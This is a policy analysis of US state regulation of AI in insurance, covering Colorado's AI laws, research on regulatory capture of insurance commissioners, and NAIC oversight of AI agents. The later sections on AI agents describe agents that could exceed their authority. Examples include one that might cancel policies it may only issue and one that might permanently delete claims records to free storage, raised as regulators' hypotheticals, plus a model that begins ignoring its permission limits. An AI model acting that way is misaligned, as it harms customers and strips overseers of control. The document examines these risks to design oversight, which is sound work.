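Of the three laws, only the 2026 one came with any money. The first estimate was $100,403 and 0.8 of a post for an assistant attorney general to consult the public and write the rules. It fell by more than half within two days because the Department of Law lowered its workload estimate, according to Colorado Joint Budget Committee Staff's *SB26-189 JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026). That left about five months of one lawyer's time. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) still described the process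 as "extensive".

Those five months matter because on April 27 a federal court had ordered the attorney general not to begin enforcing the 2024 act, or any law amending it, until the office finished its rules and the court ruled in xAI's lawsuit. The Division of Insurance, which may update its own rules on what insurers tell customers, received nothing because the analysts expected the work to be minimal.

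### Whether legislators need only judge aims

Supporters of legislative leadership can reply that legislators don't need to understand models to decide what is fair, and that others can work out how to achieve it. Legislators vote on laws about drug approval and bridge safety without being chemists or engineers, and few people think this disqualifies them.

The reply works for a law that names a duty and leaves the technical detail to an agency, but less well when legislators must define which systems the law covers. The 2024 act defined an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Officials in the same state government interpreted this definition very differently.

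Colorado's Judicial Department, which runs the courts and probation services, thought the definition covered any work a computer did without a person. It estimated that compliance would cost $673,957 and require 7.6 posts in the first year, mostly in probation, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 24-205 Final Fiscal Note* (2024). The legislature's analysts read the definition more narrowly and put the cost at zero, because they assumed that most state systems followed rules written by people and so fell outside the act.

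That assumption held for about a year. By September 2025, software companies had added generative AI to many ordinary office products, and the state's technology office was cataloguing them. Agencies still disagreed about what the act covered, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025). The Judicial Department had asked for seven positions to bring its probation software, which gives people risk scores, into line with the act, but received only half a position.

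The disagreement affected both what the law cost and whom it would protect. One landlord might score applicants with a fixed formula that takes off 40 points for an eviction, while another uses a model trained on past tenants. An applicant with an eviction might fare equally badly with both, but the analysts read the 2024 act as imposing duties only on the second landlord.

The 2026 law would probably cover both. It applies to technology that uses personal information and computation to score people or otherwise help make decisions about them. But according to the analysts, it leaves out tools that summarize information for a person to review later. If a third landlord's software wrote a paragraph about an applicant that included someone else's eviction, and an agent refused the applicant after reading it, the landlord could argue that the law did not apply. In closing one gap, legislators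 may have opened another for a type of product that is becoming more common.

Regulators have had trouble with definitions too. Insurers' advisers told the NAIC in June 2026 that its questions sometimes used "model" and "system" interchangeably. Lindsey Stephani of NAMIC, the mutual insurers' association, asked whether simple rules-based tools counted as AI. In version 5.0, the regulators clarified the terms "AI system", "AI model" and "AI program", along with the tests for material and direct effects.

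Regulators and legislators differed in how they learned of the problem and how long they took to respond. The regulators began their pilot in March 2026, some states were reviewing companies' answers by June, and a revised text was ready by the end of August. Colorado's legislators replaced their 2024 definition two years later, before any company had to apply it. An insurer that doesn't understand an exhibit can write to the examiner and ask, while a company that misreads a statute may learn of its mistake from the attorney general. Until 2030, though, the 2026 law generally gives companies 60 days to fix a violation before they face penalties.

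Legislators can avoid much of this by regulating conduct, as Arizona did for medical necessity denials. They can judge a rule like that without knowing anything about software. Where a duty depends on the technology, the statute could state the aim, let the department define the covered tools, and fund the staff to do that.

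## Evidence of industry influence on regulators and legislators

If a statute lets a department decide which tools it covers, insurers have a reason to lobby the department. Many commissioners have worked for insurers or will later. If that makes them too lenient, that is a reason to let legislators lead, unless insurers influence legislators just as much. Researchers have measured influence on both groups, though mostly in decisions unrelated to AI. For AI, the best evidence comes from comparing successive drafts of the rules.

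### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", because it has a lot at stake in each decision and voters cannot follow them all. One of his examples was state limits on truck weight in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. The limits were tighter where railroads carried freight over shorter distances, where trucks competed with them best. But they were also looser where the roads were better, as an official serving the public would want.

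Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, according to Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. The phrase later became a common explanation for almost any regulatory failure. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, objected to researchers who work out the purpose of a rule from who gains by it. Nearly every rule benefits somebody, so that method will always find a culprit. They define capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should therefore:

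1. say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute;
2. show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry;
3. show that the industry worked for the change and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the regulation's benefits, but the public still gains from it. If lobbying led a department to examine 10 insurers' models instead of 20, that would be weak capture, because 10 examinations are better than none.

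The first condition is the hardest to meet. The legal scholar David Engstrom (2013) warned that any charge of capture requires a difficult judgment about what policy would have been without the industry's influence. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that statutes could define the public interest, so that an agency is captured if it serves the industry at the expense of what legislators enacted. This test works well for Colorado's insurance department, which has a detailed statute to carry out. It can't be used to show whether insurers captured the legislature, because it assumes that the statute is sound. According to the review *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, Carpenter treats capture of the statute as a separate type.

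Honest persuasion can look much like capture. The American Academy of Actuaries told Colorado that its draft test would flag harmless variables. Insurers stood to gain if the state accepted this objection, but it was correct. Telling persuasion from capture requires asking whether the reason for a change was good, and whether officials would have accepted it from someone with no job or campaign donation to offer.

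### Commissioners who join the industry

Between a third and a half of insurance commissioners go on to work for the industry. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, counted them in 2016. The economist Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva built a longer record from networking profiles and press releases for *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (2021). The most recent count is *Tracking State Insurance Commissioners* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against industry influence.

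| Count | Joined the industry after office | Worked in it before office |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Public Integrity, 2016 | Half of the 109 who had left in the previous decade | 24 of the 50 then in office |
| Tenekedjieva, 2000–2018 | 37 percent of 271 | 34 percent of 271 |
| Revolving Door Project, March 2026 | 23 of the 56 most recent former commissioners | 23 of the 56 now in office |

The figures differ partly because the researchers defined industry jobs differently. Tenekedjieva left out commissioners who became lawyers or consultants, although some of them work for insurers.

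A commissioner who wants a job with an insurer might go easy on the industry or enforce the law strictly to show competence, so these moves alone don't prove leniency. Tenekedjieva tested for leniency using financial examinations, which check that an insurer can pay its claims. Regulators are supposed to examine each company at least every five years, but a commissioner can order an examination sooner and decides what action to take afterward. Tenekedjieva compared commissioners who later joined the industry with those who did not, controlling for lasting differences between states, national events such as the financial crisis, and each department's budget, staff and number of insurers.

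Regulators who later took industry jobs completed 3.1 to 3.8 fewer examinations a year, when the average was about 30, or 12 to 15 fewer over a four-year term. They were also about 14 percent less likely to examine a company early, and their examinations were 7 percent less likely to make a company correct its accounts.

Tenekedjieva found that these commissioners reacted less when an insurer's capital fell. They should have reacted faster if they did fewer examinations because they were better at choosing which companies to examine. They also imposed fewer of most other kinds of penalties, so they did not make up for the fewer examinations that way.

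Her best evidence about motive comes from cooling-off laws, which restrict the jobs that former officials can take for a set period. Twelve states changed their laws between 2000 and 2017. After the laws became stricter, commissioners who would later join the industry examined more companies and were more likely to require corrections to those companies' accounts. Commissioners who were lenient only out of sympathy for insurers would have had no reason to change.

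Tenekedjieva's estimate that this leniency could cost consumers up to $27 billion a year is much less certain. It is a rough calculation based on how many corrections she thinks stricter commissioners would have required and how far sales fall after a correction.

Her results concern insurers' finances, not their treatment of customers, so they are indirect evidence about AI. Insurers' home states conduct almost all financial examinations, and other states usually accept the results. But this arrangement could matter for AI too, because states also concentrated on insurers based within their borders in the NAIC's 2026 pilot of AI examination questions. If a home state were lenient, an applicant refused in another state, such as Denise Walker, could lose protection without having a vote in the home state.

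Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, by contrast, found that regulators who move between government and private jobs enforce rules more strictly than their colleagues. Their results and Tenekedjieva's could both be right if strictness depends on what the employer wants. A company that hires for skill rewards a strict regulator, while one that hires for contacts may reward a friendly one. Among the former commissioners whose insurance jobs Tenekedjieva could classify, 54 percent had jobs that relied on government connections.

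The link between joining the industry and prices is weaker. *Regulator performance, regulatory environment and outcomes* (Grace and Phillips, 2008) compared auto insurance prices from 1985 to 2002 in states where regulators had to approve rates in advance and states that left rates to competition, and found no significant difference overall. Prices were slightly higher under commissioners who later joined the industry, and were also higher under those who were popularly elected or later sought higher office. According to the Revolving Door Project, Grace and Phillips attributed the higher prices under office-seekers to attempts to win the industry's support for future campaigns. Some commissioners who described themselves as consumer advocates lowered prices.

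Former commissioners now also work for companies that sell data and AI tools to insurers. The Revolving Door Project lists a former Iowa commissioner, in office from 2013 to 2017, as a later board member at Carpe Data and an adviser to Pinpoint Predictive. These roles are not improper, and he left office years before the NAIC wrote its AI bulletin, but they show a gap in cooling-off laws. The project counts 29 states with such laws, most of which only stop former commissioners from lobbying their old department, usually for less than two years. Under those laws, a former commissioner can immediately advise a vendor on what the department is likely to ask.

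### Dinners, emails and a vacated ruling

The Center for Public Integrity's reporters also collected more than 3,700 pages of emails from 13 states. They found commissioners dining with lobbyists who were often former commissioners. While deciding a hospital's billing complaint against United Healthcare, the Arkansas commissioner met repeatedly with the insurer's lawyers and lobbyists over lunch and drinks. She ruled for the insurer in 2008. A judge later vacated her orders because of "an appearance of impropriety", but by then she was working for the company.

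Commissioners who spoke to the reporters said contact with insurers was part of the job. Iowa's Nick Gerhart said regulators had to understand the companies' business, and Mississippi's Mike Chaney said access "gets you in the door" but does not earn better treatment. The NAIC pays for a small group of consumer advocates to attend its meetings.

Friendly emails are weaker evidence of influence than they seem. Carpenter and Moss make a similar point about a famous 1892 letter in which a railroad lawyer advised against abolishing the federal railroad commission because it would come to share the industry's views. The letter shows what one lawyer expected, not what the commission did. The Arkansas case is stronger evidence because it connects the contact to a particular ruling, but one case cannot show how often this happens.

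### How elections affect commissioners

Eleven states elect their insurance commissioner. Insurers and their employees were among the top donors to candidates in at least six of those states, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Elections should make officials answer to the public, but they can also lead officials to delay unpopular decisions.

Leverty and Grace (2018), in *Do elections delay regulatory action?*, studied about 3,200 property and liability insurers from 1989 to 2011, a period with 300 state elections. Regulators were 78 percent less likely to take control of a failing insurer in the year before an election for commissioner, or for governor where the governor appoints the commissioner. Because states hold elections in different years, Leverty and Grace could compare insurers in states nearing an election with insurers in other states at the same time.

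The number of solvency staff and routine examinations stayed about the same before elections, while the number of discretionary examinations changed, so the delays did not happen simply because commissioners were too busy. Elected commissioners delayed more than appointed ones, who delayed only when the governor faced a close race.

The officials were protecting themselves, and their delays probably made failures more expensive, partly for other insurers, so this isn't capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. The delays do weaken the argument that elected officials will supervise companies better. An elected official might also hesitate to announce, just before an election, that a large local employer's AI had wrongly refused thousands of applicants.

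Leverty and Grace also found a partial remedy. Under an NAIC model law that took effect in 1994, regulators must act when an insurer's capital falls below set levels. Every state adopted it, and delays before elections shortened, particularly under appointed commissioners. There is no similar trigger for AI. Under the NAIC's model bulletin, a commissioner who learns that an AI model treats customers unfairly can decide whether and when to act.

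### Insurers as legislators

The Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, began collecting data on state legislators' occupations in the 1960s and 1970s. In *What Happens When Insurers Make the Insurance Laws?*, Hansen, Carnes and Gray (2018) gathered data on legislators in 30 states and ran three tests of whether their occupations matter.

The first analysis covered insurance bills and amendments in 2007, 2009 and 2011. A legislature where 5 percent of members had worked in insurance considered about 270 fewer than one with no such members. The average was 516. Adjusting for the year and the total number of bills reduced the difference to 118, which could have been due to chance. Also adjusting for lobbying, party control, the size of the industry and the legislature's resources raised it to 472, which was statistically significant. All three estimates point to fewer bills, but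 they vary too much to be a good guide to the size of the effect.

Their second test covered 3,706 insurance bills from 2011 and 2012. Members with insurance backgrounds held about 2.6 percent of seats but took part in introducing 13 percent of the bills, as sponsors, cosponsors or members of a sponsoring committee. That comparison exaggerates their role because many bills have several sponsors. If a bill had five sponsors chosen at random, the chance that at least one had an insurance background would be about 12 percent. Primary sponsorship is a more useful measure. Members with insurance backgrounds were the primary sponsors of 6.3 percent of the bills, more than twice their share of seats.

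For the third test, the researchers classified 500 bills by whether they would help or hurt insurers' profits, then trained a text model to classify the rest. The model matched their classification 73 percent of the time. Of the bills that members with insurance backgrounds backed, 48.8 percent favored the industry, compared with 41.7 percent of the other bills. Once the researchers controlled for the sponsor's party and other characteristics, the gap shrank to about 3 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

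Legislators' industry backgrounds seem to affect which subjects legislatures take up more than how friendly the resulting bills are to the industry. Landry found no significant link between electing more insurers to state legislatures and insurance industry profits. Industry experience can also be useful. In NCOIL's 2025 debate, Senator Lana Theis of Michigan drew on her work processing health claims.

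Legislators can also take whole bills from lobby groups. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez compared state bills with model texts from the American Legislative Exchange Council, through which companies and mostly conservative legislators draft legislation together. He found that legislators relied on these texts more where they had less time and staff to write their own. This makes part-time legislatures especially vulnerable on a technical subject like AI. A model bill isn't necessarily bad, and states also copy those of the NAIC and NCOIL, but few legislators can notice what a lobbyist's draft leaves out.

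### Lobbying on Colorado's general AI act

Companies lobbied Colorado's legislators heavily over the 2024 AI act, and in 2026 the legislature replaced it with a law that does not require impact assessments or impose a separate duty to prevent discrimination. Colorado requires professional lobbyists to disclose their clients and the bills they work on. These records can show how much effort companies made, but not which requests legislators accepted or why.

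The replacement partly meets Carpenter and Moss's conditions. The law moved toward what companies wanted, and they had worked openly for the change. But the governor had wanted revisions from the start, the original act faced a lawsuit, and legislators had sincere doubts about its cost. The same legislature also passed both laws, which reflect different ideas of the public interest. Whether the change looks like capture or a correction depends on whether one considers impact assessments essential or unworkable.

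### The word "bias" in the NAIC bulletin

The NAIC published drafts of its model bulletin in July and October 2023 and took written comments on both. ThinkAdvisor's *Regulators, Groups Fight Over AI Rule Fit* (2023) reported that October that some groups wanted loose guidance and others wanted tight guidance. The most revealing argument was about whether to use the word "bias".

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) asked regulators to remove every reference to "bias" from the NAIC model bulletin, arguing that state insurance law does not use the term and the bulletin was supposed to explain existing law. The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, thanked regulators in its *Comments on NAIC Model Bulletin* (2023) for addressing its earlier concerns and proposed more edits. The regulators then deleted the formal definition of "bias" from the last draft, according to Mondaq (2023),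 but kept the word itself.

In the final debate over the bulletin in December, Lindsey Klarkowski of NAMIC, which represents mutual insurers, said the word "bias" would create "a standard not tethered to the bulletin's governing laws" (Hilton, 2023, *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over ‘bias’*). Consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum proposed replacing it with "unfair discrimination". According to the law firm Day Pitney, both industry and consumer representatives worried that the word had no basis in existing statutes.

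Commissioners also disagreed about the word "bias". Carlton Fields' *In the Big Top Spotlight* reports that North Dakota's Jon Godfread favored "unfair discrimination" and Colorado's Michael Conway suggested "statistical bias". Iowa's Doug Ommen preferred to delete the word because regulators had not agreed on its meaning. The committee chair, Kathleen Birrane of Maryland, saw no need for a new definition (ProgramBusiness' *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving ‘Bias’ in Text*). The committee kept the word, and Iowa abstained.

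The Chamber's reason was sound, because a bulletin cannot create a legal standard, and using a word with no legal meaning invites disputes about whether it has done so. But leaving "bias" undefined may be worse for consumers than either alternative. To a statistician, a model is biased if its predictions are systematically wrong. If a model correctly predicts 2 deaths per thousand in one racial group and 4 in another, it has no statistical bias, but an insurer that uses it may still refuse many more people in the second group. The insurer could truthfully tell an examiner that it had tested for bias without having compared refusals by race.

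This is poor evidence of capture, because the industry's main request failed, its reason was good, and a consumer advocate agreed that the word was a problem. Some changes also went against insurers. In the October draft, the NAIC (2023) added a lack of transparency and explainability to its list of AI's risks to consumers.

A less noticed edit may have mattered more. Carlton Fields reports that the one change the committee adopted at its December meeting was a clarification that insurers need to audit outside vendors only where their contracts allow it. This is reasonable for existing contracts, since an insurer cannot demand records that its contract doesn't entitle it to see. But it gives insurers less reason to insist on audit rights in new contracts. A better edit would have exempted existing contracts and expected audit rights in new ones.

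### What changed in Colorado's rules

Colorado's Division of Insurance published a first draft of Regulation 10-1-1 in February 2023 and adopted the regulation that September. The first draft covered disproportionately negative outcomes for people with any trait protected by the 2021 statute. The adopted version requires insurers to look for unfair discrimination by race only.

Insurers benefited from the narrower rule, but there was a practical reason for it. They can use BIFSG, an established method, to estimate race from names and addresses, but they have no comparable way to estimate religion or sexual orientation. That reason is weaker for sex, which life insurers already record, although they also use it openly in pricing. Showing regulatory capture would require evidence that insurers asked for the change and that the Division accepted it for a reason other than the lack of data. A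 public timetable for adding the other traits would have made the practical explanation more convincing.

The Division's testing draft drew more specific objections. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Updates on Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2023) lists questions about whether the draft set the right limit on premium differences, whether the tests would be workable with so many variables affecting a premium, and whether insurers that tried in good faith to comply should have a safe harbor from liability.

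The first two questions were fair, given the flaws in the draft. A safe harbor that protected a company from fines for a problem its own tests revealed would give companies more reason to test honestly. If it also let the company keep using the model, the test would achieve little. The 2021 statute already requires the Division to give insurers reasonable time to fix a discriminatory model, so they needed protection only from penalties for past use.

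In June 2024 the ACLI presented its own version of the testing rule. An industry draft is not suspicious in itself, because insurers know their data and the Division had asked for comments. The Division could run both versions on the same past applications to see which models each would allow. If the ACLI's version cleared a variable only because it predicted deaths within every racial group, it would correct a mistake in the state's draft. If it also cleared a score that predicted nothing and mainly separated one group from another, it would protect insurers and harm applicants. The Division could publish the comparison without identifying any company.

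The missing race test comes closer than any other part of the AI rules to meeting Carpenter and Moss's conditions. The statute defines the public interest, since legislators told the commissioner to write rules on testing for discrimination. After insurers objected to its draft and proposed an alternative, the Division instead waived test reporting indefinitely.

There is no proof that this pressure caused the delay, which the lack of money, the flaws in the draft and the legal risk could also explain. If industry pressure contributed, the result is weak capture, because insurers still have to document their models and answer to the Division for them. The case that pressure caused the delay would be stronger if the Division received money and a legally safer design and still adopted nothing.

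### Whether the pilot shows independence

Regulators can reply that they went ahead with the 2026 pilot despite heavy criticism from trade associations. They only partly met the ACLI's objection to including generalized linear models, and they kept the exhibit on data sources that the ACLI wanted to delete, which a captured regulator would probably have dropped.

But answering regulators' questions burdens insurers much less than changing a model. The answers are confidential, no state has to use the questions, and each insurer decides which of its models count as high-risk. Insurers could oppose such a project at first and still find it tolerable, especially if it made a stricter statute seem unnecessary. An insurance department would show its independence more clearly if it ordered an insurer to stop using a profitable model and published its reasons.

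### Which venue the evidence favors

The studies do not show that either regulators or legislators are less open to industry influence. The evidence of leniency is stronger for commissioners than for legislators, partly because researchers can count commissioners' examinations and follow their careers. Legislators leave fewer comparable records, and a bill that nobody introduces leaves none. No study has followed the same dispute through both venues to see where insurers did better.

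The AI rules suggest that organized opposition matters more than whether regulators or legislators are in charge. Doctors pressed for limits on AI in health insurance denials, and many states passed them. Life insurance applicants have no comparable group, and neither legislators nor most insurance departments have given them much protection. Moving oversight of life underwriting from insurance departments to legislatures would still leave applicants without organized support.

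The research supports limiting a commissioner's discretion. Cooling-off laws made regulators who later joined the industry stricter, and fixed capital levels reduced delays before elections. Legislators must write both kinds of limit into law. A similar limit for AI might require a department to open an investigation when an insurer's refusals differ by race by more than a set amount, and to publish its reasons if it takes no action.

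## Which venue suits more capable AI

A duty to investigate unequal refusals takes effect only after an insurer has refused people, which may be too late with some newer AI systems. An AI agent can carry out a decision as well as suggest one, because it works through a series of steps toward a goal and uses other software along the way. An insurer could have an agent read an applicant's medical records, set the terms and issue the policy. Few insurers have gone that far, but in 2026 regulators began asking how they would oversee such a system, though part of that oversight is outside their authority.

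### An agent that issues policies

In a hypothetical case, an insurer's model refuses Denise Walker a 20-year, $250,000 policy. The insurer then replaces the model with an AI agent, and she applies again. The agent requests her medical records, summarizes them, chooses a risk class and premium, issues the policy, and saves its summary in the customer database.

One record lists diabetes for Walker's father, but the agent's summary attributes it to her, so she pays $65 a month instead of $40, or $6,000 more over 20 years. In the first two years of a life insurance policy, an insurer can generally contest a claim if the customer left something important out of the application. If Walker dies in that period, a second agent in the claims department may compare her application, which doesn't list diabetes, with the database, which does, and refuse to pay her family.

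A scoring model could have misread the record too, but an underwriter might have noticed before the insurer issued the policy. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told regulators in August 2026 that an agent's error can trigger others and move through a workflow before a person can step in, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). Errors are also more likely in longer workflows. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it makes at least one error for about 49 of every 1,000 applicants in a five-step process, and for about 182 in a 20-step process.

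Imsirovic recommended that the level of approval depend on the action, because looking up information carries less risk than changing coverage or sending a payment. For Walker's agent, that might work as follows:

| Step | A plausible mistake | Whether the insurer can undo it | A suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request records | Obtains another patient's file | No, because the agent has already seen private data | Access only to people who have signed a consent form |
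| Summarize them | Gives Walker her father's diagnosis | Yes, if the summary links to the original page | Regular checks of summaries against records |
| Set the terms | Charges too much | Yes, with a refund | A person approves any price above the standard rate |
| Issue the policy | Commits the insurer to the wrong terms | Difficult once the customer relies on the policy | A limit on the amount of cover the agent can issue |
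| Save the summary | Spreads the error to other systems | Only if the insurer knows which systems used it | A log of every entry and every later use |

### Changes without a new model

An insurer usually tests a model before using it and again when the model changes. Testing an agent this way is harder because much of its behavior comes from things outside the model. Imsirovic listed these as the agent's instructions, retrieved information, memory, tools and permissions. Changing any of them can change how the agent treats customers.

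A vendor may also update the model itself. Suppose the company that supplies Walker's insurer releases a version that writes shorter summaries and more often drops the words "father" or "mother" before a diagnosis. The insurer's prices are now less accurate, though it has changed nothing. It could protect itself by keeping 500 old applications with known correct answers and running them through every update. If the old version misread 5 and the new one misreads 20, the insurer should refuse the update. To do so, it needs a contract that includes the right to advance notice and time to test, and Imsirovic said such rights can be much harder to obtain than other controls.

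Capability can also grow without an update. Imsirovic cited tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, had models attempt multi-step cyberattacks. Raising the models' budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text they read and write, improved performance by 59 percent without retraining. That figure doesn't transfer to underwriting, but an insurer that gives its agent more time, more attempts or a web search tool may likewise get a system that does things nobody tested. As Imsirovic put it, approving the model may not be the same as approving the deployment.

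The regulators' examination questions don't fully account for changes to an AI agent's tools, permissions or budget. In Exhibit C of the supplement, insurers report a high-risk model's name, version, purpose and last test date. If Walker's insurer let its agent search social media, all four answers could stay the same. Examiners could also ask when the company last made such a change and whether it tested the agent afterward.

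### What developers are building

The August panel also discussed *How are AI Agents used?*, a study that UK AISI carried out with the Bank of England. Merlin Stein, whom UK AISI lists as the study's author, counted 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools were built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. One might let an agent read a calendar, while another might let it send money.

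Stein's team sorted the tools by whether they help an agent perceive, reason or act. Tools that act, by running code or operating a computer, rose from 24 to 65 percent of monthly downloads over 16 months. General-purpose tools that work in open settings such as the web rose from 41 to 50 percent of downloads, and 95 percent of those downloads were of tools that can act. Open settings are harder to control than a restricted connection to a single database.

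Most of this activity has little to do with insurance. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of downloads, while 14 percent of tools supported finance and business management. Most tools for taking actions serve work with moderate stakes, but finance was an exception. Developers publish these tools in packages called servers, and the number of servers that could make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Many of these servers handled cryptocurrency payments, which may be impossible to reverse.

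The study is better evidence of what developers are making than of what insurers are doing. Downloads don't measure use, and the count covers only public tools, so it would miss a claims-payment tool that an insurer built for itself. Imsirovic told regulators that agents in insurance were mostly in early pilots and in lower-stakes roles, such as answering common questions or helping with research. In November, Blosfield (2026) reported in *Insurance AI's Next Test* that Chris Newman, chief executive of the insurance technology company ACORD Solutions Group, similarly described insurers as beginning to look toward agents.

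Regulators therefore have some time, though perhaps not much. An insurer can buy an existing payment tool without training its own model. More than half of the servers newly published in January 2026 showed signs that AI had helped write them, up from 6 percent a year earlier, so a shortage of programmers may not slow their supply.

### The panels of June and August

On June 1, 2026, the NAIC's working group on AI asked outside advisers what its guidance was missing. Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik of the law firm Eversheds Sutherland named agents that exceed their authority, errors that spread to other systems, data that changes in real time, and new cybersecurity risks. According to the minutes (NAIC, 2026), she thought the model bulletin was a solid foundation but did not account for agents that operate beyond a single underwriting or marketing tool. She said both the bulletin and the examination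 questions might need to address agents specifically.

The bulletin covers human involvement and a system's entire life cycle, but it sets no expectation that an insurer limit what a system can do, record each action or be able to reverse it. An insurer's written program could therefore meet the bulletin's expectations and still leave Walker's false diagnosis in several databases.

Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada asked the June panel whether insurers were using test environments where an agent could work without permanently changing anything and a person would decide whether to act on the result. Michael David Ruiz of the consulting firm Deloitte said he had not seen this working smoothly in practice. Wilson-Bilik said it was too early to know how testing would develop.

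In August, Stolyarov said that an employee can correct false information a chatbot gives a customer, but an insurer might never recover if an agent permanently deleted its claims records to free up storage. Imsirovic answered that early adopters tended to have sound controls, and that he worried more about insurers that were new to the technology and might not have thought it through.

Mary Block of Vermont compared an AI agent to a nonhuman employee who needs supervision. She wanted insurers to plan for shutting down an agent as they would for suddenly losing a key employee. The comparison suits existing insurance law, which holds insurers responsible for what their employees do. It fits less well on scale, because an agent can repeat the same mistake across thousands of files, while a careless underwriter might mishandle a few a day.

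Regulators responded within three months. Version 5.0 of the examination questions, ready at the end of August, adds a definition of agentic AI as systems that pursue objectives over multiple steps without needing human input at each one. Examiners using the open-ended version of Exhibit B also ask how the insurer assesses autonomy and reversibility.

But the checklist version has no equivalent question, so a department that chooses it won't ask about either. Exhibit A puts generative and agentic models in the same column, although Ruiz had recommended separating them in an insurer's inventory. An insurer with four systems that draft letters would report the same number as one with four agents that pay claims. An examiner would have to read the accompanying descriptions to tell them apart.

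### Connecticut's proposal

Connecticut has gone furthest toward turning these concerns into obligations. Rodriguez reported that in December 2026 its Insurance Department proposed that insurers keep testing the AI they use in underwriting and claims and have a way to halt unauthorized actions. The department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024), the state's version of the NAIC bulletin, already has insurers based in the state certify each year that they meet its expectations. Commissioner Joshua Hershman had asked Imsirovic in August how regulators should vary their demands by the type of AI and its risk.

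The two parts of the proposal address different faults. If Walker's agent had permission only to issue new policies but started canceling old ones, a control on unauthorized actions should stop it. That control would not catch the false diabetes diagnosis, because the agent had permission to summarize records and set prices. Ongoing testing might catch it if the insurer compared the summaries with the original records.

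Halting an agent also doesn't repair what it has already done. Suppose an agent issues 400 policies a day, and the insurer takes ten working days to notice that 4 percent of the policies are based on misread records. Stopping the agent protects the next applicant, but 160 customers already have the wrong terms. The insurer needs a log to find them and a way to correct every system that copied the error. Imsirovic asked for both when he said companies should be able to reconstruct an agent's actions and return a process to a safe state. Connecticut would improve its proposal by requiring insurers to reverse harmful actions as well as stop them.

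The proposal would also have more force as a regulation than as a bulletin, because only a regulation could carry penalties. Insurers could challenge a regulation in court, as they did over credit scores, but their case would be weaker here because Connecticut would be controlling how they use a tool, not banning something legislators had expressly allowed.

Connecticut's legislature also passed the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, which was due to take effect around October 1 (Cueto, 2026, *AI law is live in nine days*). The state also adopted rules for AI in health plans that serve more than 270,000 people, mainly public employees and their families (Udoma, 2026, *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans*). Walker's life insurance application would fall outside the health plan rules. Other states that want to copy Connecticut will need to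 know which institution covers which decision.

### Companies that a department doesn't license

The agent that misread Walker's records might come from a small software vendor that rents its model from a large AI company. Connecticut's Insurance Department licenses the insurer, but not the vendor or the AI company. The department can order the insurer to stop using the agent, but to change the agent itself, it has to rely on the insurer's contract with the vendor, and then on the vendor's contract with the AI company.

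Insurers differ in how much they can get from such contracts. A national company spending $20 million a year may be able to negotiate advance notice of updates and a right to test them, while a Georgia insurer spending $20,000 will probably have to accept the standard terms. Regulators could help the smaller company by making the same demands of every insurer, because a vendor that refused to meet them would then lose the whole market rather than just one customer.

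The NAIC's working group on third-party data and models has been developing a more direct approach, a framework under which vendors that supply insurers would register with state insurance departments. Many states already license the advisory organizations that collect loss data and supply it to insurers for pricing. Departments would probably need new authority from their legislatures to require most other vendors to register or to punish those that don't.

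A register would be particularly useful when something goes wrong. If examiners in Iowa found that a vendor's agent confused patients with their parents, they could look up which other insurers used it and warn those insurers' regulators. Without a register, each department has to ask its own insurers, and a company that doesn't know what its vendor's product is built on can't give a full answer.

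The register's scope would depend on the definition of a vendor. If it included only companies that design products for insurers, the large AI company would stay off the list. If it included anyone whose model an insurer used, every developer of a general chatbot would have to register with insurance departments. A reasonable compromise would be to register the companies that sell to insurers and require them to name the general model their products are built on. Regulators could then count how many insurers depended on each developer without supervising the developer's whole business.

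### What frontier developer laws add

Legislators have begun to regulate AI developers themselves. California and New York put their laws on advanced AI developers into effect in early 2026, while Connecticut's legislators chose to concentrate on protecting workers, renters and consumers from harmful uses, according to Mahadevan's *It's not too late* (2026).

California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws target catastrophes. California defines these in much the same terms as the FRONTIER Act in Congress, with a threshold of $1 billion for property damage. An agent that overcharged 4,000 life insurance customers by $25 a month would cost them $1.2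 million a year. An insurance department would consider that a serious harm, but it is far too small to count under either law.

New York's arrangement could still help insurance regulators. The RAISE Act places its oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates insurers. Beinsure's *New York opens AI office* (2026) reports that the state appointed Marc Gilman to oversee compliance. If a developer told the office that its model had begun ignoring limits on its permissions, the department could ask insurers whether they used that model. The act's confidentiality rules would determine whether staff could share the information, but in most states no single agency would have both the developer's report and the insurers' answers.

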